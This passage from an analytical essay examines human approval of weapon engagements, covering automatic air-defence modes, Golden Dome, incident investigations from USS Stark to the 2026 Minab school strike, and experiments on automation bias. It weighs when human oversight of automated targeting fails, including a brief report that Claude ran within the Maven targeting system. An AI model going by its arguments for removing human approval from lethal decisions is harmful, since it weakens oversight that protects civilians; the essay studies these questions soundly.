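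Bode and Watts, who worked with the campaign group Drone Wars UK and support a treaty, acknowledge the limits of their evidence. Many capabilities are secret, manufacturers may exaggerate, and governments use "autonomous" to mean different things. The largest gap is rules of engagement, since a system may have an automatic mode that its crew never uses. Bode and Watts deliberately included weapons involved in well-known disasters, so the failures they study cannot show how often such systems fail. Their catalogue is good evidence that automatic modes are widespread, but weaker evidence of how often crews rely on them.

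### What confines an automatic mode

Many opponents of autonomous weapons tolerate these defences. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots observed in 2020 that Phalanx and Iron Dome operate within tight parameters in relatively controlled surroundings and attack munitions, not people. Directive 3000.09 also exempts supervised defences of this kind from its senior review.

Each limit makes a mistaken shot either less likely or less harmful. If a gun fires at a false missile track over empty sea, it may waste only ammunition. The protection is weaker when the targets include vehicles that carry people, such as the helicopters and small boats that the current Phalanx can also engage. A small defended area helps because few non-hostile objects fly towards a warship at the speed of a missile, so a track that does is probably hostile. That probability matters in the test for when human approval is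 worthwhile. Patriot covers far more sky, where the probability is lower and varies more.

An Aegis captain who activates Auto-Special for one attack knows roughly which ships and aircraft are nearby. The longer the mode stays on, the more the surroundings can change without anyone reconsidering the criteria. A crew on site can notice such changes, turn the key or abort a missile. But Hawley quotes a general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and found that having someone at the console guarantees little, because people are bad at monitoring a machine that almost never requires them to act.

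Bode and Watts do not think these limits can substitute for judgment at the moment of firing. They want operators to understand how the system chooses targets, know the situation and be able to question the machine. It is doubtful that any crew of a close-in gun could meet these conditions against a fast missile that appears without warning.

### Guns and lasers against drones

Drones are now putting pressure on those limits. In August 2025 Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who headed the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, said that future defences should identify a threat and then "auto-select" the right weapon to defeat it. Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* reported this as a call for defences that need no human involvement. But the quoted wording does not rule out human approval, since software can choose between a missile and a jammer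 and still wait for someone to approve the shot. He also considered it more important to add sensors, intelligence and people than to rely on autonomous weapons alone.

The main problem with drones is their number. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 100 seconds to cover 5 km, which is enough time to approve one shot but not fifty separate ones. The Marine Corps' MADIS, a vehicle-mounted defence, combines a radar and cameras with a jammer, a 30 mm gun and Stinger missiles. Defense One reports that MADIS tracks threats much faster than a person can, and that the defence company Anduril won a $200 million contract to make it more autonomous. The article does not establish that MADIS fires its gun without approval.

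Kunstmann describes how the US Navy has adapted Phalanx to protect bases on land from rockets and mortars, and also uses it as a platform for lasers. A laser beam reaches its target almost instantly, while an interceptor needs time to fly there, so a laser could leave a person slightly more time to approve the shot. But the beam must stay on a drone long enough to damage it, so a single laser can only attack a swarm one drone at a time, and time spent on approval reduces the time left to fire at the remaining drones.

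There are also more things to hit by mistake on land. Defense One notes that a ship in open water is unlikely to cause a disaster by shooting at a boat speeding towards it, whereas a gun near a city fires over houses. The commentary *Machines Under Command*, in The American Mind, would allow autonomous engagement of missiles that are too fast for humans to react to, but would require a person to authorise each engagement in a dense city.

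Pentagon leaders have also begun to treat delays in other kinds of approval as dangerous. In a memo dated 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected version in November required them to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memo concerns matters such as radio frequencies and safety reviews, and does not abolish approval of individual shots. But if officials must record the harm of waiting and not the harm of a hasty decision, they will have a reason to approve too much.

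### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, is meant to connect sensors and interceptors on land, at sea and in space. General Michael Guetlein, its director, told the Senate in April 2026 that it would cost about $185 billion through 2035. *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* (2026) describes a coalition of companies building the shield's command system but does not specify whether a person will approve interceptions. Slides from an earlier industry day mention an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", but officials did not explain what this would mean in practice, according to Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025).

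Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, predicts "fully autonomous command and control", with nobody in the loop or on it, in the transcribed discussion *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors* (Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, 2025). Older US defences were designed for one or two missiles from a country such as North Korea and could allow about 20 minutes for each. A Russian or Chinese attack might involve many missiles at once, while jamming cut the links between sensors, interceptors and commanders. No command centre would have complete data, so each part of the defence would have to operate with whatever data it had.

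Porter supports this with a calculation about hypersonic missiles. An interceptor receives updates on its target's position while it flies, then has to find the target with its own sensor less than about seven seconds after the last update. This is a good reason not to have a person steer the final approach, but it does not show that nobody could have approved the launch, since the interceptor is already in flight by then. Porter's points about numbers and broken communication links are stronger, because a supervisor cannot veto an engagement they are not told about.

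Others working on missile defence would keep some role for people. Major General Frank Lozano, who ran the Army's missile programmes, told Defense News in 2025 that AI should take over tasks now done by operators, but with "trigger points" at which the software must return the decision to a person. Lozano's main aim was to reduce staff. Golden Dome's missiles might sit in containers or in the ground, with soldiers checking on them only every couple of weeks. They would then lack the on-site crew that limits older automatic modes. Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton proposed moving people from in the loop to on the loop, and cutting a team of a dozen to "two men in a can". Two people could hardly examine hundreds of tracks, so they would mostly have to choose between stopping every engagement and stopping none.

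The strongest reason to keep people involved is that Golden Dome would have to stand ready for years without an attack. Almost everything its sensors detected would be harmless, and mistakenly intercepting another country's rocket could start the crisis the shield is meant to prevent. Commanders could require human approval in peacetime and pre-authorise automatic fire once they had confirmed a large attack, much as an Aegis captain activates saturation doctrine. Porter's argument about timelines does not rule this out, although an attack that cut communications early might leave no time to switch. ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service, and it wants certification before the government awards contracts. If ARI is right that these conditions are hard to change later, Golden Dome's designers need to provide for both settings now.

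Broken links would also be a problem for a rule requiring AI models to agree, because models in different places could not reach a quorum if jamming cut them off from each other. Putting several models in each interceptor or ground station would avoid that, but Porter expects enemies to feed false data to the sensors. Models that rely on the same sensor could then all agree to fire at a decoy.

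## Incident reports: how much time people had and how they used it

When a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft or fails to stop a missile, investigators often reconstruct the engagement from recordings and testimony, sometimes to the second. Their reports help show whether the crew had no time to judge or had time and used it badly. Lack of time explains less of what went wrong than the argument about speed implies.

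### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at USS *Stark*, an American frigate in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The frigate had a Phalanx gun, anti-aircraft missiles and decoys, but its crew used none of them. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the US Navy's investigation. The US Naval Institute's *Stark Report* treats his findings as more authoritative than a House committee's, because his team cross-examined everyone involved while the committee interviewed only enlisted sailors.

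An American radar plane had been tracking the Mirage since about 20:00, and another ship relayed its position. At 20:15 the captain told the officer in charge of the combat information centre to keep a close eye on it. *Stark*'s own radar detected the jet at about 20:58, just after the captain left the bridge for his cabin. At 21:03, with the jet 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked to warn it by radio. The officer in charge, who expected it to fly past, answered "No, wait". Nobody in the room noticed when the Mirage turned towards *Stark* at 21:05.

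The pilot fired the first missile at about 21:07. By then the officer had seen the turn and was trying to reach the captain. The weapons control position was vacant, and the technician who operated the Phalanx had gone to the toilet 17 minutes earlier. The crew sent two radio warnings at 21:08. A lookout's shout of "missile inbound" never reached the officer in charge. The missiles struck at about 21:09, 20 to 30 seconds apart.

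The crew therefore had about 11 minutes from radar contact, four from the turn and two from the first launch. Nobody had prepared to fire, so waiting for approval did not delay a shot. Their mistake was to assume that the jet was harmless, although intelligence officers had warned them about indiscriminate Iraqi attacks and the rules of engagement did not require them to wait to be hit before firing.

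Of these cases, *Stark* still best supports an automatic mode. The Phalanx stayed in stand-by throughout. If someone had switched it to automatic when the Mirage turned, it could have fired while the officers were still looking for the captain. It might not have saved the ship, because the gun had intermittently failed one of its tests, the crew had not fired it since March, and nobody turned the ship to give its weapons a clear line of fire. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes Sharp's conclusion that the combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed". The investigators accused the captain of "laxness".

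### USS Vincennes, 1988

After *Stark*, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules stressing that they did not have to be shot at before responding. On 3 July 1988, less than fourteen months later, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board.

The Airbus had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force shared with airlines, while *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats. The ship's Aegis system recorded the airliner's track and most of what its operators did at their consoles, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty could compare the data with the crew's memories in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

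| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or decided |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New track 47 nautical miles away, with a civilian transponder code | "Unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | Climbing past 6,000 feet, same civilian code | An operator reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles | An officer tells the regional commander that the ship will fire at 20 miles; another suggests an airliner |
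| 06:52 | 10,000 feet at 20 miles | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 11,000 to 12,000 feet, still climbing | Near the end of the minute, a sailor reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | Nearly 13,000 feet at launch | The captain gives the order at 06:54:05 |

Fogarty calculated that Captain Will Rogers had known of the possible threat for about 3 minutes 40 seconds when he decided to fire. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, because the gunboats had occupied him until the aircraft was about ten miles away. Holding fire when the airliner was 20 miles away had gained roughly a minute and a half at its speed, but nobody used that time to check the identification.

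The F-14 report probably came from a misdirected query. An operator had pointed the ship's friend-or-foe equipment at the airliner as it took off, then left it aimed at the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty believed that unusual weather had carried a signal from a military aircraft on the ground out to sea, where the ship's equipment picked it up.

The report of a descent is harder to explain, because the sailor who made it had a display that should have shown the aircraft climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone under stress unconsciously bends new information to fit what they already expect. The senior air-defence officer passed the report to Rogers without checking the display in front of him. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude in real time.

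This is almost the reverse of the usual worry about automation, in which a person accepts a machine's mistake. Aegis had the right altitude and transponder code throughout, and Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on that data alone. But Aegis could not identify aircraft types. An automatic mode with criteria as loose as the crew's assumptions might also have fired.

Rear Admiral Anthony Less, Rogers's superior, was one of two other commanders who could have provided a check. He agreed to the engagement and told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He was on a flagship in Bahrain with no usable live data link, so he based his approval solely on the crew's mistaken account.

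The captain of USS *Sides*, about 18 miles from *Vincennes*, had his own radar and judged that the aircraft was no threat because of its path, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar signals from it and his experience of earlier flights. A sailor on *Sides* recalled growing excitement and yelling about a commercial airliner. But the captain turned his attention to another aircraft, and nothing required Rogers to ask for his opinion.

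A rule requiring both ships to agree might have saved Flight 655, but the captain of *Sides* was partly answering a different question. One of his reasons was how far the aircraft would pass from *Sides*, whereas it was flying straight at *Vincennes*. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also doubted that correcting the F-14 report would have changed much. He reasoned that the track would have gone back to "unidentified assumed hostile", and that an attacker could use a civilian code. Crist, however, thought the false report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal.

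Crowe's objection shows why a second check needs a rule for what happens when the checker is unsure. A checker who cannot identify the aircraft will not stop the shot if "unknown" counts as hostile, but will stop it if firing requires a positive identification.

Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and recommended no discipline for anyone. Crist decided to censure the air-defence officer by letter, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the censure withdrawn.

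### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, flying directly at the battery. The battery's crew queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer, probably because the transponder's power supply had failed without warning the pilots.

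According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado had just begun its descent, and if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Deciding quickly therefore contributed to the accident. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

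The computer's criteria were also too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than just those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They had no picture of the wider airspace and had not loaded one set of friend-or-foe codes. The British investigators describe the battery as operating "autonomously", but they mean that it was isolated, not that it fired automatically.

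American investigators found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", followed the rules and not been negligent, according to the US Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Hawley says the units in both Patriot shootdowns were in automatic mode, but according to the British summary, the crew decided to engage and launched the missile. Because the crew was trained to trust the computer, approving the shot may have differed little from failing to veto it.

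On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries had told a command centre that they had detected an incoming Iraqi missile. The reports agreed, but both were wrong. Because both came from Patriots, the second was weak confirmation of the first. In its published summary, the military did not explain the misidentification but found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures.

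The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. About 60 Patriot units were deployed, and they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even an error that occurred once in a million observations could be expected to cause a shootdown.

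The board described the Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic", which heavy missile attacks would require but which was a poor match for that war. The board recommended more operator control and better identification equipment and communications. The encrypted friend-or-foe system had already performed poorly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

More control would also have required different training. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, the general in charge of Army air defence complained of a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation" among Patriot crews. Hawley, quoted by Breaking Defense, calls an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". Even with an approval button and a full minute to decide, such a crew could still have pressed the button whenever the computer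 recommended firing.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, a Revolutionary Guards air-defence unit near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board. The unit used a Tor, a short-range Russian-made system. The 2021 final report by Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board attributed the misidentification to the crew's failure to realign the Tor properly after moving it, which left its bearings wrong by more than 100 degrees. A plane climbing away from Tehran's airport therefore seemed to be approaching the city.

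According to the Iranian investigators' timeline, the operator fired about 45 seconds after detecting the airliner. About 25 seconds after detection, the operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. The operator fired about 20 seconds later without an answer, and launched a second missile about half a minute after the first. A Revolutionary Guards commander had earlier said that the operator had only ten seconds to decide.

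Iran's procedures required approval from higher command, and an operator who lost contact was supposed to hold fire. The rule was right for this case, but the operator was able to launch without following it. A lock that needed a signal from the coordination centre would have prevented the launch. It would also have disabled the unit whenever an enemy jammed its communications, which is why armed forces are reluctant to install such locks on air defences.

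The operator feared the time it would take to restore contact, not the time a superior would need to think. Even a short conversation might have helped, because controllers at the civilian airport knew the airliner had just taken off. Canada's forensic team, which examined the case because many of the dead were Canadian citizens or residents, found no evidence of a premeditated attack. But it criticised Iran's account as incomplete and held senior officials responsible for leaving the airspace open.

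### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from USS *Harry S. Truman*, the aircraft carrier it was protecting in the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. *Gettysburg* also fired at a second F/A-18, which escaped. The carrier group had been defending itself against missiles and drones launched by Yemen's Houthi movement, and the cruiser's crew mistook the returning jets for anti-ship missiles.

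A person approved these shots too. The Navy's investigators, whose report became public in December 2025, found that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given the information available across the carrier group. The captain had lost track of the situation, and the watch team did not push back hard enough to correct the mistake. The systems for identifying friendly aircraft also had problems, and the cruiser had trained too little with the rest of the group.

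This case offered the most obvious independent check of all the air-defence cases, because the carrier's crew had launched the jets and knew they were in the air. A shared picture of the airspace was supposed to give *Gettysburg* the same information, but no rule required the cruiser's crew to wait for another ship's crew to agree. Such a rule would have delayed the response to a real missile. But a carrier group can at least decide beforehand who will confirm the identity of its own aircraft, which the crew of *Vincennes* could not have done with Iranian airlines.

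### Approving targets when no missile is on the way

Air-strike planners usually have more time than air-defence crews, but they can still spend only seconds on each decision. The best-known example comes from journalism rather than an official investigation. Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article in +972 Magazine about Israel's Lavender system relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. According to the officers, it marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspects in the first weeks of the war, and the army knew that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. One officer described reviewing dozens of targets a day for 20 seconds each, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and feeling like nothing more than "a stamp of approval".

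The Israeli military disputes this. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to check each target independently. The article is therefore good evidence of what some users say they did, but not of how every unit worked.

If the officers are right, this is a clearer example of erosion than any of the air-defence cases. They said that in earlier wars the army approved only senior commanders as individual targets, and only after a long check of the evidence. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, they said, the army extended the practice to junior militants, and officers still approved each name but no longer had to examine why it was on Lavender's list.

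Officers had little time for each name because the list was so long. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. Five minutes might still be too little time to decide whether to kill someone, but giving every name that long would take about 3,080 hours, or roughly 39 days for ten officers working eight hours a day.

During the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams work at once, so the average does not measure how long anyone spent on a single target.

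One strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. The deaths and the use of Maven in the campaign are established, but the software's role in choosing the school is not. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cited US officials and blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

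Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Even if someone approved the target, it matters how long that person had and whether they saw anything more recent than the file. If the officials' account of outdated intelligence is right, a second reviewer with the same file would probably have agreed, and recent images of the site would have been a better check.

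### Was approval too slow?

| Case | Time people had | Who decided to fire | What went wrong with approval | Could an independent check have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stark* | 11 minutes from contact, 2 from launch | Nobody | Nobody prepared a shot to approve | Little, since warnings were already arriving |
| *Vincennes* | 3 min 40 s | Captain, with a superior's agreement | Both relied on false reports | Possibly, from *Sides* |
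| Tornado | About 1 minute | Crew, or the computer without a veto | Crew trusted the classification | Yes, from a wider air picture |
| F/A-18, 2003 | No public figure | Soldiers acting on two batteries' reports | Both batteries were wrong | Yes, from a different type of sensor |
| Flight 752 | About 45 s | Operator alone | Operator fired without the required approval | Yes, from air traffic control |
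| *Gettysburg* | Unclear | Captain | Captain misjudged friendly jets | Yes, from the carrier |
| Lavender | 20 s, by one user's account | Intelligence officers | Too many targets, too little checking | Yes, with separate evidence |
| Minab | Unknown | A human, according to Amodei | Not established | Possibly, from recent images |

No crew in these cases had a justified shot ready and lost it while waiting for permission. *Stark* comes closest, because an automatic gun might have fired in the last two minutes, but the officers had wasted the previous nine. Someone with authority approved a mistaken shot on *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg*, and probably in the Tornado case. In the Flight 752 case, the operator made a decision that the rules reserved for someone else.

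The best counterexample is the Patriot's nine engagements of ballistic missiles, which went well under a largely automatic protocol. Hawley believes they were too fast for a person to approve each shot, and that may be true. But a success in automatic mode cannot show whether the same crew would have failed if it had needed to approve each shot.

More checkers would not have been enough by themselves. Rear Admiral Less and the second Patriot battery both supported a mistake because neither had sufficiently different evidence. The captain of *Sides* and the crew of the *Truman* were better placed to object. The main lesson for a rule requiring AI models to agree is that the models also need different evidence. Three models reading the false report of a descending F-14 could all have recommended firing, while one model reading the Aegis data might have detected that the aircraft was climbing.

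Delay itself could also have helped in the Tornado case. If a quorum had taken even a few extra seconds, the computer might have reclassified the track before the models decided. On *Stark*, the same delay would have been harmful once the missiles were in the air.

Incident reports are a biased sample, though, because human approval rarely produces a report when it works. The day before *Vincennes* fired, USS *Halsey* warned away a potentially threatening Iranian F-14. The *Vincennes* investigation mentions that encounter in a single sentence of background. Officers must have looked at a doubtful track and decided to wait on many other occasions. Without a count of those occasions, nobody can use these cases to calculate how often human approval fails.

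The bias is weaker for the claim that approval is too slow, because a ship that waits too long and is hit does get an investigation, as *Stark* did. If waiting for permission had often caused such losses, some of the reports should show it. But few American ships faced large missile attacks in these decades, and crews who expected one could switch to an automatic mode beforehand. The reports therefore mostly lack the cases in which human approval would be hardest.

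Militaries also investigate themselves and decide what to publish. A Washington Post story reproduced in the AI Incident Database reports that the findings on White's F/A-18 took more than 20 months to appear. Investigations can also affect the next crew's judgment. Fogarty listed the attack on *Stark* among the reasons Rogers decided to fire. The lesson of that attack was not to wait too long, but waiting would have saved 290 lives in Rogers's case.

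## Experiments on approval, veto and time pressure

Incident reports record the mistakes people approved far more often than the ones they stopped. Experimenters can count both because they decide beforehand which of a machine's recommendations will be wrong. Human-factors researchers call approval "management by consent" and a veto "management by exception". In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan use these terms for the Patriot missile system's two modes. In automatic mode, they write, an operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision, which they consider too little time to sort out false targets and check for friendly aircraft.

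### Pilots who approved the wrong thing

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested how well 30 Boeing 757 pilots caught problems before approving the automation's actions. Each pilot flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict that the pilot should have caught before letting the automation proceed, but the pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure.

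Some of the conflicts were in the instruction itself. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) gives the example of an order to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In other cases the instruction was sound, but the automation carried it out in a way the pilot did not expect. Pilots were particularly bad at catching these conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. An operator might make the same mistake with a weapon, by correctly approving a shot at a missile without noticing that the software is also set to fire at the aircraft behind it.

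*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) explains that such surprises go unnoticed because pilots in automated cockpits tend to check only the instruments they expect to change. Time pressure makes this worse, because hurried people use less of the evidence, or use it superficially, and stick to one strategy. But more time would not always help. In one simulator study that Olson describes, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page showing an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar numbers.

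Distrust of the automation did not make pilots better at checking it. In the dissertation *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that pilots detected fewer conflicts when they had high trust in air traffic control, and also when they had low trust in the automation. By analogy, an officer who distrusts targeting software might still approve a target because it came from headquarters.

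These experiments measured how well experienced professionals caught errors in a familiar task. They did not compare approval with a veto, and the pilots were not under fire. The results still count against the common advice to require approval because it keeps people alert. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, prefer approval to a veto for that reason, except when almost no time remains. Olson and Sarter's pilots had to give approval and still missed the conflicts. However, Cowen and Williams also want displays that set out each step of the machine's decision and make the operator question it.

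### One operator, several weapons

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) tested the veto more directly. Each operator supervised four simulated drones that had to destroy a set of targets within a limited time. The software offered four levels of help, the highest of which was management by exception, which gave the operator a veto. Operators did best on several measures with the veto, but they also destroyed more friendly targets by mistake.

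Whether the veto was better overall therefore depends on how many missed targets one friendly loss is worth, as in the decision rule for when approval is worthwhile. The conditions also differed in both the operator's authority and the design of the display, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Operators did worst with a collaborative level of help, which predicted when they would be overloaded and suggested ways to avoid it. When they saw the predictions, they tried to perfect all four drones' schedules at once and became overwhelmed.

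Mitchell and colleagues also measured how long the drones waited for their operator. They divided the delay into time spent interacting, time spent in a queue and time lost because the operator had lost track of the situation, which accounted for most of it. So the delay in approving a shot may come mostly from the time the operator takes to notice that there is a decision to make, rather than from deciding or pressing the button. A veto removes this delay because the machine goes ahead without waiting, but an operator who has not noticed a problem cannot veto it.

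The number of weapons an operator supervises also affects performance. In an experiment described by Cummings and colleagues, operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk cruise missiles. Performance fell significantly at 16, whether new targets appeared every four minutes or every two. This is only a rough limit on how much an operator can handle, because each condition had only 13 or 14 results.

Tests of an aid for redirecting Tomahawks in flight also revealed a potential for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. More automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance. When Cummings and colleagues showed military personnel two displays for assigning missiles to missions, they generally found the detailed one too much work, but felt the simpler, graphical one left out information they needed to understand the problem.

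The US Navy had run into the same difficulty on *Vincennes*, whose crew misread correct data. After the shootdown, the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS, to improve crews' displays and training. One prototype display plotted an aircraft's recent altitude and listed the evidence for and against treating it as a threat, which might have exposed the false report that the airliner was descending. The training encouraged sailors to pass on important information before anyone asked for it and to review their own mistakes after an exercise.

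Cowen and Williams describe a later display for ship defence that showed completed, current and emerging tasks as icons, so that operators could put less effort into searching raw data and more into supervising the mission. Work of this kind aims to improve operators' judgment in the same few seconds. It does not show whether they should use that time for an approval or a veto.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

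In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with no time limit, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

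In most rounds, the participants then received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. The estimated chance that they would do so in response to an AI was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

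But a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake, because about half the advice was right. Better evidence that experience helps comes from participants who had done badly during practice. Among those with little AI background, only about half of the changes were from wrong to right, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. However, few people had that much background, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

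In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check that advice, the cadets switched from their own answer to a wrong one from the AI 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the survey group.

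Those percentages understate how common automation bias was, because they include rounds in which the AI was right. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets had about an 8% chance of following the AI when it was wrong, compared with about 18% for the public.

The cadets responded more than the public did to how well tested an adviser was, and changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested one. Kahn and colleagues cautiously credit military education for this, and it is what good training should produce. But the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft does not require knowledge of AI and that most people still know little about it. The result is encouraging, but we cannot tell the effect of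 training from those of selection and timing.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion, an unwarranted reluctance to rely on a machine. This figure is probably much too high. They analysed 516 cadet rounds, almost exactly the 519 or so expected if they had counted every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%). In many of those rounds, the cadet must already have given the right answer and so had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

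### How many errors would approval catch?

An approver can let a machine's mistake through by switching from a correct answer to the machine's, or because they had already made the same mistake. The experiment's figures for automation bias count only the first case. The practice scores, which show how often people were wrong before they saw any advice, can be used to estimate the total roughly.

| Out of 100 wrong AI recommendations | Cadets | Comparable public |
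|---|---|---|
| Person already wrong | 23 | 48 |
| Person right, but persuaded by the AI | 8 | 18 |
| Errors caught | 69 | 34 |

By this estimate, cadets would catch about two-thirds of the AI's errors and the public about one-third. Most of the missed errors would come from people's own difficulty identifying the aircraft, not from trust in the AI. The public scored 52% in practice, hardly better than guessing, and people who can't identify the aircraft can't reliably catch the AI's mistakes.

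Real approvers might do better, since they would have more training and better information than three features of a drawing. But several features of the experiment probably made errors easier to catch than they would be in a war:

- **Practice had no time limit.** People were probably wrong more often in the timed rounds.
- **The errors were random.** A real image that is blurred or misleading may fool the person and the machine alike.
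- **The AI was wrong about half the time.** Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A good targeting system might therefore get less scrutiny than this bad one.
- **People answered before they saw the advice.** Operators of a real system often see its recommendation first, and may never form a view of their own.

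The last of these would be the easiest to copy in a real weapon. An operator could mark a track as friendly or hostile before the computer showed its classification, although this would take longer than just confirming the computer's answer.

The experiments provide less evidence about the effect of having less time. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds both increased the pressure and completely hid one feature of the aircraft, so the difference cannot be attributed to lost time. Olson and Sarter found that time pressure reduced the number of errors pilots caught, but their results cannot be used to estimate how many errors someone would catch with 5 or 50 seconds to check a radar track.

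To get that number, researchers would have to give people the same wrong recommendations under both approval and a veto, varying how much time they had and how often the machine was wrong. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, varied two of these factors, the level of automation and the quality of the machine's advice, in a simulation of one person supervising several drones. Until an experiment also varies the time available, the "false engagements prevented" in the decision rule will be largely a guess.

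### Fear, fatigue and blame

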